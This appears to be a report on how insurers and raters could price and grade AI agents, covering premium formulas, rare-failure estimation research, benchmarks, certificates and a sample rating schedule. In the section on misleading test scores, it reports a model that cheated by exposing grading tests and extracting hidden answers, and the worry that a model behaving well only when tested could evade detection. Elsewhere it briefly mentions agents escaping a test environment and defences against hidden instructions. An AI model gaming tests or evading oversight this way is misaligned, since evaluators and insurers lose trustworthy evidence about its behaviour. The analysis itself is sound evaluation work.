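- The system factor covers features that affect risk in ways that are hard to quantify, such as human oversight and the quality of safeguards. One defence against hidden instructions, called CaMeL, keeps the data an agent reads separate from the commands that control it. Trout and colleagues would give it a bigger discount than a filter that tries to recognise attacks, because a creative attacker can get past the filter.
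- The sector factor reflects where the agent works. A mistake at a bank can bring in regulators, while the same mistake in a shop's stockroom probably won't.
- The accumulation factor is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces losses at many customers together. Trout and colleagues think this risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly.

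Dividing by 1 minus the profit margin leaves the insurer its profit. The formula has no separate term for staff and other expenses, so the margin has to cover those too.

Insurers in other fields have given large discounts based on inspections. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Nobody yet has the claims data to set such percentages for AI agents.

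The factors can also overlap. If the performance evaluation tested the agent with its filter on, the measured failure rate already reflects the filter, and a further discount for it would count the same safeguard twice. Similarly, a surcharge for banks would count the same risk twice if the severity estimate already comes from banks.

### What 4,000 tests can establish

Suppose an insurer runs 4,000 representative test conversations with a customer-service agent and finds two failures. All the figures in this example are invented. The agent will handle 200,000 conversations a year, 2% of its failures will lead to a claim, and each claim will cost $8,000:

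2/4,000 × 200,000 × 0.02 × $8,000 = $16,000

That is 100 failures and two claims a year. If the insurer gives a 20% discount for good safeguards, adds 25% for the sector and 10% for accumulation, and keeps a 20% margin, the premium is $22,000.

Two failures are very few to base a price on. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The 95% interval for the true average then runs from 0.24 to 7.2 failures per 4,000 conversations. Everything after that is multiplication, so the premium is just as uncertain:

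| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 4,000 tests | 0.24 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Failures in a year | 12 | 100 | 361 |
| Claims in a year | 0.24 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Expected loss | $1,900 | $16,000 | $58,000 |
| Premium | $2,700 | $22,000 | $79,000 |

The high end is about 30 times the low end. Even if the test had found no failures in 4,000 conversations, the rule of three would still allow an expected loss of up to $24,000.

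More testing narrows the estimate, but slowly. With ten times as many conversations and 20 failures, the interval for the expected loss would be about $9,800 to $24,700. Even if the failure rate were known exactly, the calculation would still depend on guesses about how many failures become claims and what a claim costs, because the test measures neither. If the share of failures that lead to claims could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $8,000 to $40,000.

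Testing also costs money. Risk & Insurance reports that running one set of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Some standards require testing every quarter. If a proper evaluation of the customer-service agent cost the same each time, the insurer would spend just under $20,000 of the $22,000 premium on testing. Trout and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost.

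The $8,000 average could also leave out the most expensive failures. Suppose one conversation in 10 million causes a $1 million data leak. Such leaks would add $20,000 a year to the expected loss, more than all the ordinary claims together, but a test of 4,000 conversations would have only a 0.04% chance of including one.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models without any tricks to get around their safeguards. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 random answers per request:

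| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A rating based on single answers would have put Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B level. After many answers, they are ten percentage points apart.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests to forecast failures in larger deployments. For each test request, they estimated the small probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful output. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows, because most of the danger usually comes from a few requests and a larger deployment is likely to include more dangerous ones.

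The researchers found that the highest probability of a harmful output rises in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests, meaning the one most likely to produce the harmful output, produces it once in 10⁴ tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10³ tries. Ten times as many requests reduced the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, the exponent would fall to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 requests, or about once in 180 tries, and to about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000, or about once in 50.

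For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 deployment requests based on 900 test requests were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still about a factor of 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the requests.

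Going from 4,000 test conversations to 200,000 real ones, a factor of 50, would be well within the range the researchers checked, which extended to about a thousand times the size of the test. They think the method would work beyond that too. But they assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same source, which is no longer true if an attacker adapts to the agent's answers or a customer starts using the agent for a new job.

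Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure each small probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition would have needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in ten. In 500 tries, the altered model produces about 50 such answers. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the alteration made it a thousand times more likely. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or one in 10,000, which is the real model's rate.

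Yang and colleagues instead changed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, without needing to collect examples of them first. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

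Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They stop at intervals, use the model's internal state to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and devote more of the remaining effort to those. An outside rater would therefore need the provider's help to use any of these three methods on a closed model.

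These estimates can also understate the risk. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some methods return zero for the rarest events. An insurer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for proof of safety.

Most of this research concerns what a model writes in response to a given request, but a mistaken payment also depends on the agent's tools, the records it finds and whether anyone checks its work. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers to thousands of customers who word their requests differently.

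### Pricing from records of an agent's actions

An insurer could also look at what an agent does on each job instead of counting passed and failed tests. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing insurance from traces, the logs of an agent's actions and messages. Each trace is combined with information about the customer, the task and the value of what the agent could damage, because the same command can be harmless on a test database and very expensive on a live one.

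The rules score each action on five features: whether anyone can undo it, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The score for the first feature is multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four, so reading a file, which scores zero on the first, always scores zero overall.

In one example, a coding agent takes ten steps to repair how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Eight steps get a score of zero and an edit to the program gets 0.081. The database update gets 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The score for the whole job is 60% of the average plus 40% of the tail, here just the worst step:

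0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.29

A formula converts this to a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and adding charges for worse-than-expected losses and for expenses brings the premium to $12,324. The insurer could also require a person to approve the database update before it runs.

The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs from four types of customer. The average pricing error was $17,700 when every customer of the same product paid the same price, and $569 with trace-based prices. This improvement depends heavily on how they built the simulation. They gave each job a hidden failure probability, generated the agent's actions as noisy copies of that probability, and then used the method to estimate the expected loss from those actions. The correlation between the estimated and hidden probabilities was 0.948.

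Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred their score because customers and claims staff can see how it works.

The results for human review are more useful. In a test on 1,000 real coding traces, one rule sent a job to a reviewer only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. It cut the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs by 72%, with 18.8% of jobs reviewed. A simpler rule that flagged every deletion, database command and financial action sent 25.7% of jobs to review and left larger losses. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers still used their own rules to assign dollar values to the losses and savings.

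Xu and colleagues admit that they calibrated severities to scenarios based on public incidents, not to closed insurance claims. They anchored the dollar amounts to 31 public cases. In a check of 300 traces, an expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. But in the audit, the reasoning behind the loss was rated a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and "partial" in the rest. They present their results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates.

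The method also needs an agent with a fixed role and limited permissions, so that its past jobs resemble its future ones. Even then, the score may not apply to other kinds of work. In coding, more drastic actions are often riskier, but a customer-service agent can fail by doing nothing when it should have helped.

### Why test scores can mislead

The $16,000 estimate assumed that the test conversations were representative of real use. Suppose the agent fails in one of every 200 refund disputes but in only one of every 10,000 other conversations. If disputes make up 5% of the test and 20% of real use, the test predicts about 69 failures a year, but the agent has about 216. Even though every test was fair, the insurer would charge about a third of what it should.

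Errors in a test matter more as real failures become rarer. If 4,000 conversations contain two real failures, a grader that wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000 adds four false failures and triples the estimated loss. Graders can also be too crude. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if it contained a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. A safety warning could contain the same keyword.

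The software around the model also affects test results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, believes that the prompts in this software and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. An insurer should test the product with the software its customers will use, because a provider's results from a different setup may not apply.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the scoring rules can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon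 under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

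Time horizon measures capability, so how to score a run in which the model cheated depends on whether it could have solved the task honestly. For a safety rating, cheating is itself a bad sign, because an agent that steals the answers to pass a test might also falsely report that it has finished a customer's job.

A model that recognises a test is harder to rate, because it might behave well only during the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't prove that the model hid anything, and METR found its open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

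Running more of the same tests doesn't remove this doubt. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent recognises tests and fails once in 100 real conversations. The expected loss rises from $16,000 to about $31,000, and another million test conversations wouldn't lower it, because an agent that recognises tests would pass those too. METR says that traditional tests before release can't rule out this kind of evasion, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

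## Ratings and certificates for AI systems in use today

Buyers and insurers who don't run their own tests can look up several published ratings and certificates, which are easy to confuse because they rate different things. Suppose a shop buys a start-up's customer-service agent, which runs on an Anthropic model. The shop might find a grade for Anthropic as a company, a grade for the model, a certificate for the start-up's agent and a certificate for how a firm manages AI. Only the agent's certificate is about the whole product that customers deal with, and a good result for any of the others is weak evidence about that product.

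### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI developers on their safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The experts, whom the institute describes as volunteers, gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about.

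There are no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides which ones matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. An A counts as 4 and an F as 0. These are the overall results, with three of the six domains:

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
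| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade is a poor guide to how much harm to expect from a company's products. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although both did better than Meta on current harms, the domain closest to an insurer's losses. The grade gives equal weight to current harms and information sharing, whose indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A regulator may care about both indicators, but they hardly help an insurer price the risk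 of wrong refunds.

Small differences in score probably mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart. OpenAI got a C+ for a score of 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and a C for 2.28 in this one. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether such differences are larger than the disagreements among the experts.

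The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume official reports are true. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. The scores also go out of date. OpenAI's C doesn't take into account its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the institute had already stopped collecting evidence.

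### Scores for written safety frameworks

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only the safety frameworks that many developers publish, which are policies on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a reason and suggest an improvement for each of the 780 scores.

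The total is a weighted average of weighted averages. For example, on a score sheet with matching weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from research and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria have equal weight, so it got 30% for dealing with known risks. That score counts for 40% of risk identification, which counts for 25% of the total, so it added 3 percentage points to the total, out of a possible 10.

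In the 12-company study, Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what others already do. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

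These scores rate companies' documented commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what the companies do. They also caution that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A careful company with a vague framework would score badly, much as a well-trained fire department does if it keeps poor records. The commitments still have some force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

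The experts who grade safety frameworks for the AI Safety Index use SaferAI's list of indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI collected, so an insurer shouldn't treat the index and SaferAI's score as independent evidence.

### How AILuminate turns violations into a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat models directly. MLCommons sends each model 12,000 private prompts designed to bring out harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, then uses other AI models to judge which answers break its rules. The grade depends on the percentage that do, mostly in comparison with a reference. MLCommons also publishes another 12,000 prompts for practice.

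According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference comes from the results of two openly available models. If the reference had violations in 2% of its answers, an invented figure, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
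| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% | More than 720 |

A model with violations in 1.5% of its answers would be rated Good. If MLCommons switched to safer reference models with a violation rate of 0.8%, the same model would drop to Fair. MLCommons explains that a good grade means a model's risk is no higher than the reference's within what the test covers, not that the model is risk-free.

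The top grade, Excellent, doesn't depend on the reference, but it is hard to show that a model meets it. MLCommons also grades each hazard category separately, and if it divides the prompts equally, each category has 1,000. By the rule of three, a model with no violations in 1,000 answers could still have a true violation rate of up to 0.3%, three times the limit for Excellent.

The overall grade is based on far more answers, but errors by the automatic judges matter more for the highest grades. If they wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a perfect model would have about 12 apparent violations and would miss the top grade about half the time. MLCommons lists noise from automatic evaluation among the benchmark's limitations.

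Several leading models were rated Good or Very Good, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but all did worse on adversarial prompts. MLCommons is developing a separate benchmark for such attacks. The draft doesn't name the models tested, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

Developers can ask MLCommons to test a system, and OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that the system can be a bare model or one with filters around it. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, without long conversations or tool use. A group at MLCommons is working on a standard for testing the reliability of agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

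The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, has announced another set of model scorecards, RiskRubric.ai, whose core ratings are free to browse. The alliance also has a separate certificate for organisations, STAR for AI.

### Certificates for products and organisations

Unlike a grade, a certificate shows only that an organisation met the standard, so a buyer can't use it to rank two certified suppliers.

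Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks that firms using AI agents can follow. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO here is the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office that grades fire departments. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. STAR for AI deals mainly with cybersecurity, and AIUC-1 with AI agents that businesses deploy.

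| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First released | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Revised | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required every quarter, with pass marks |
| Technical instructions | Few or none | Suggestions | Detailed | Detailed |

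The comparison favours AIUC-1, but several people who worked on the comparison are employed by that standard's developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The report's disclaimer counts three authors, including the lead author, as company employees, while its title page lists four. The report says its authors reduced the conflict of interest by asking the same questions about all four standards, using only the published texts, and listing AIUC-1's disadvantages. Readers can check each cell of the table against the standards, but the company's staff still helped choose the questions.

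An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation has procedures for managing its AI. The standard applies to every kind of machine learning, including film recommendation software, so it can't contain many instructions for agents. It also doesn't need frequent revision, so two firms certified a year apart have probably met the same requirements. The standard is therefore more like the Insurance Services Office's building code schedule, which gives most of its credit for staff and routines, than like an inspection of one building.

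STAR for AI has much more detailed technical requirements, but a firm could protect its AI system well against attackers and still have an agent that gives customers wrong answers. STAR for AI requires reliability tests but doesn't set a score that the system must reach.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the rated system, because a product must reach set scores in standardised evaluations. Its quarterly revisions can add new kinds of attack soon after researchers discover them. But certificates from January and October may be based on different requirements, and Trout and colleagues admit that the standard is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". An operator that updates its agent every month would also release new versions between the quarterly tests.

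AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the foundation model or the cloud servers, so the certificate doesn't cover defects that many agents share.

### Cowbell's AI factors

Cowbell, the insurer that announced a policy for AI agents in November, also scores how firms use AI. The score is Cowbell's own product, which it offers to brokers and uses to help decide whom to insure and at what price. It already rated firms' cyber risk on eight factors and has added three for AI:

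- AI Exposure is about whether the firm knows which AI systems it runs, what they can affect, and whether people can review or reverse their decisions. It doesn't mean exposure in the usual insurance sense of the amount of use.
- AI Vulnerability is about how reliably the systems work, including how often they make things up, how well they resist manipulation, and how much they depend on outside suppliers.
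- AI Assurance is about governance, such as access controls, red teaming and records of changes. It also considers whether the firm follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework.

Cowbell plans to collect the data continuously through software connected to the customer's AI systems. If this works, the score could change soon after an agent gets permission to send payments, much as FM learns of a closed sprinkler valve before its next visit. How well it works will depend on what the software can detect. A log may record that an agent issued a refund but not whether the customer was entitled to it.

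Cowbell's announcement doesn't include a formula, weights or results, so outsiders can't work out how much a missing safeguard lowers the score. But Cowbell, like FM, loses money if it rates its customers too generously.

### One false refund promise under each scheme

Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days, but its AI agent tells a customer that she can get one after 60 days. Rating and certification schemes differ widely in whether they would detect this kind of mistake.

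An AI system's false promise about a shop's refunds would not affect SaferAI's score, which covers plans for catastrophes. AILuminate would probably not detect it either, because its prompts are for general-purpose chat systems and a judge would need the shop's refund policy to know that the promise is false.

The AI Safety Index measures truthfulness with two sets of benchmarks, TrustLLM and those of the Center for AI Safety. They are two of the nine indicators for current harms, which is one of six domains. If an expert weighted the nine indicators equally, the two sets together would make up less than 4% of the overall grade, and they also cover behaviour other than truthfulness. They test the developer's model without the instructions and documents that the shop's agent uses. The mistake itself would affect the grade only if it became a publicly reported safety incident with serious actual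 or potential harm.

Trout and colleagues show that the four standards treat such false statements, often called hallucinations, very differently. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention them. It requires an organisation to define and document how it checks that its AI works, so the shop could presumably comply by using a test that tolerates one false promise in 100 conversations. STAR for AI has a general control for invalid outputs, which include false statements, but doesn't prescribe how to prevent them. The NIST framework names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but the shop doesn't have to follow them.

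AIUC-1 has controls for false statements. One is a filter that checks whether the source documents support an answer, and another shows the customer where the answer came from. The product also has to pass tests by a third party. In this example, the filter could compare "60 days" with the shop's policy and stop the message. But if the shop has shortened its refund period and forgotten to update the document, the filter will let the false promise through, and the citation will make it more convincing.

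Cowbell includes the rate of made-up answers in its vulnerability factor and separately considers what the agent can do with them. An agent that drafts replies for an employee would count as less risky than one that pays refunds itself, even if both are wrong equally often. The rate of made-up answers affects the frequency of losses, while what the agent can do mostly affects their severity.

To calculate the expected loss, an insurer would still need to know how often the agent makes a false promise. It can't tell from an AIUC-1 certificate alone whether that happens once in 200 conversations or once in 20,000. The test results behind the certificate would be more useful, if the supplier agreed to share them and the test conversations resembled the shop's.

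### How the schemes justify their grades

Alabama compared insurance claims from FORTIFIED houses with claims from neighbouring houses. The AI schemes justify their grades in other ways. SaferAI compares frameworks with good practice in older industries, and MLCommons compares models with two other models. Trout and colleagues used only the texts of the standards, so their comparison can't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Cowbell, an insurer, reports no claims results for its AI factors, but it could compare scores with claims once it has enough of both.

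The Future of Life Institute uses incidents as evidence for its grades. The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and how the company responded to them. A company may have a low grade because of an incident, so finding that low-graded companies had more incidents before June 2026 wouldn't show that the grades predict incidents. A fair test would count only incidents that happened after the Institute finished collecting evidence, starting with the Hugging Face attack, and would adjust for how much people use each company's models.

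## Building a rating schedule for an AI system

None of the current schemes publishes a points schedule for a whole AI product. Trout and colleagues propose one, modelled on the Insurance Services Office's fire schedule. Their composite score would combine how current the agent's safeguards are, how robust its monitoring is, how it performed in stress tests, and how closely the organisation's governance follows best practice. They don't suggest points, weights or classes, and leave it to an industry body to develop the schedule.

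A shop's AI customer-service agent that pays refunds can show how to fill the gaps. All the items, points, cut-offs and scores for this agent are illustrative. Only the proposals with a named source come from the literature.

### The use and the harms covered

The shop's agent answers questions about orders and pays refunds of up to $500. Its rating schedule covers three harms: wrong refunds, leaked customer data, and false promises that the shop has to keep. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up.

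The list leaves out problems such as copyright claims and offensive replies. A longer list would make the grade seem more complete, but good marks for avoiding copyright claims could then hide bad marks for refunds. If the shop later lets the agent pay suppliers, the grade no longer applies.

### Hazard and protection

Hazard is how much damage the agent could do if nothing stopped it, and protection is whatever prevents or limits that damage. The fire schedule separates them by calculating how much water a building would need, then measuring how much the town can deliver.

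The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has a useful list of hazards. Some make a failure more harmful, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records rather than only read them, and irreversible actions. Others make a failure more likely, such as complex tasks, freedom to choose the steps, and exposure to untrusted websites. The list also includes the sector in which the system is used.

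The list doesn't include the capability of the underlying model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Their five levels range from the user directing every action to the user only being able to watch. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's capability similarly informs how much autonomy it gets but doesn't determine it. A very capable model that can only draft replies is therefore a low hazard, provided it can't get around its limits. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July, so an auditor should try to get around the limits instead of just reading about them.

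Published hazard scales vary. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* has three steps, from a "copilot" that can't run code to a "prime mover". *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. A tool that only looks up information gets 1 for impact, and one that writes to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10. But the head of the business unit assigns the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, so an outside rater would have to redo the scoring.

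Human oversight is easy to count twice, because requiring approval both reduces an agent's autonomy and adds protection. In the shop's schedule, hazard therefore covers the actions the agent may take without approval, and protection covers how well reviewers catch its mistakes.

The software company Dayos, a case study in IMDA's framework, sorted its IT support requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, such as password resets, without an engineer. That tier makes up 60% of requests, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

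A rater could apply the same idea to a whole product and base its hazard level on the most dangerous thing it is allowed to do on its own. Answering questions about orders would be low hazard, paying refunds up to $500 would be medium, and paying refunds without a limit would be high. The shop's agent therefore has a medium hazard level.

### Items an auditor can check

Wherever possible, a rating schedule should score how a system performs rather than which features it has. Trout and colleagues compare checking whether a car has brakes with checking whether it stops within a certain distance.

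Cyber insurers learned that answers to their questionnaires can be unreliable. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve recalls that applicants said they used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, when half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began to verify the answers only after a wave of ransomware in 2020 and 2021. They can also scan a firm's systems from outside, but Proeve points out that a scan of a chatbot doesn't reveal what the agent has authority to do or which actions need approval.

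For the shop's agent, the schedule might look like this:

| Part | Item | Points | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refund limit in the payment software | 10 | Tries to pay more than $500 |
| | Filter on outgoing messages | 8 | Sends messages containing fake customer data |
| | Rollback | 7 | Has the shop restore the previous version, and times it |
| Monitoring | Complete logs | 10 | Traces a sample of refunds back to the request |
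| | Human review | 10 | Plants wrong refunds and counts how many reviewers catch |
| | Alarm and shutdown | 5 | Triggers an alarm and times the response |
| Stress tests | Long, manipulative conversations | 10 | Counts wrong refunds and false promises |
| | Hidden instructions | 10 | Counts leaks and wrong refunds |
| | Faults in connected systems | 5 | Feeds the agent false order data |
| Governance | Control of changes | 10 | Compares the running version with the approved one |
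| | Incident and near-miss records | 10 | Checks whether known failures appear in them |
| | A person with power to stop the agent | 5 | Interviews that person |

The system gets points for the refund limit only if the payment software enforces it. IMDA recommends such controls rather than instructions to the agent, which the agent may stop following or an attacker may bypass.

### Setting weights without losses

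Each of the four parts gets 25 points here. This equal split is convenient, but no evidence supports it. A rater without loss data could set better weights in three ways.

Structured expert judgement is one way to value the items in a rating schedule. Experts separately estimate the value of each item, compare their reasons and then revise their estimates. The organisers can give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, though few such questions exist for AI losses.

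OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, used expert consensus in its scoring system for security flaws in AI agents. The system starts with a flaw's ordinary severity, out of 10, and raises it according to ten features of the agent. Each feature has the same weight, so keeping a long-term memory counts as much as acting without human approval. The system then multiplies the result by a number from 0.67, for strong protection, to 1, for none. OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that it will adjust as it gets data.

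These choices can determine the grade. One of OWASP's examples scores 9.9 without protection, which is Critical. Multiplying by 0.67 for strong protection gives 6.6, which is Medium. If the experts had settled on 0.75, the flaw would be High. With 0.67, no flaw with strong protection can be High, because even the maximum score of 10 becomes 6.7.

A second way is to give each item points in proportion to how much it reduces expected loss. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) suggests something similar for its composite score, with weights for the severity and likelihood of each risk. Weighting by expected loss fits an insurer's purpose best, but the estimates come from tests and have the same errors as the tests. An insurer also can't simply add together the reductions from different items.

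If wrong refunds would cost the shop $60,000 a year, a filter that stops half of them saves $30,000, and so does a reviewer who catches half. If they catch mistakes independently, together they save $45,000, not $60,000. Whichever one the rater counts first gets credit for $30,000 and the other for $15,000. If both catch only the same obvious mistakes, the second adds no savings. Testers can measure this overlap by running the same conversations with each safeguard on and off, but this is hard to do for governance because it can't easily be switched off.

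The third way is to borrow weights from a related line such as cyber insurance. Cyber claims are a better guide to how much losses cost than to how often they happen, and Xu and colleagues used them only for costs. The value of a control may not carry over from cyber insurance to AI systems either. Many cyber controls keep intruders out, but the shop's agent can pay a wrong refund with its own valid login.

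Even in cyber insurance, the benefit of insurers' security requirements is disputed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They think the requirements help but acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical. Insured firms may also have been more careful to begin with.

A sensible rater would probably combine all three, using switch-off tests for safeguards, borrowed claims for the cost of leaks, and experts for the rest. It should also check how much the score depends on the weights. An agent with 20 out of 25 in each of the four parts scores 80 whatever the weights are. One with full marks in three parts and 5 out of 25 in the fourth also scores 80 if the weights are equal, but 68 if the fourth part is worth 40 points and the others 20 each, and 92 if it is worth 10 and the others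 30 each.

### Combining the parts

With equal weights, those two agents show how much the combining rule matters:

| Rule | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 25, 25, 25, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 80 | 80 |
| Sum minus half the gap between the best and worst parts | 80 | 70 |
| Four times the geometric mean | 80 | 67 |
| Cap at four times the worst part | 80 | 20 |

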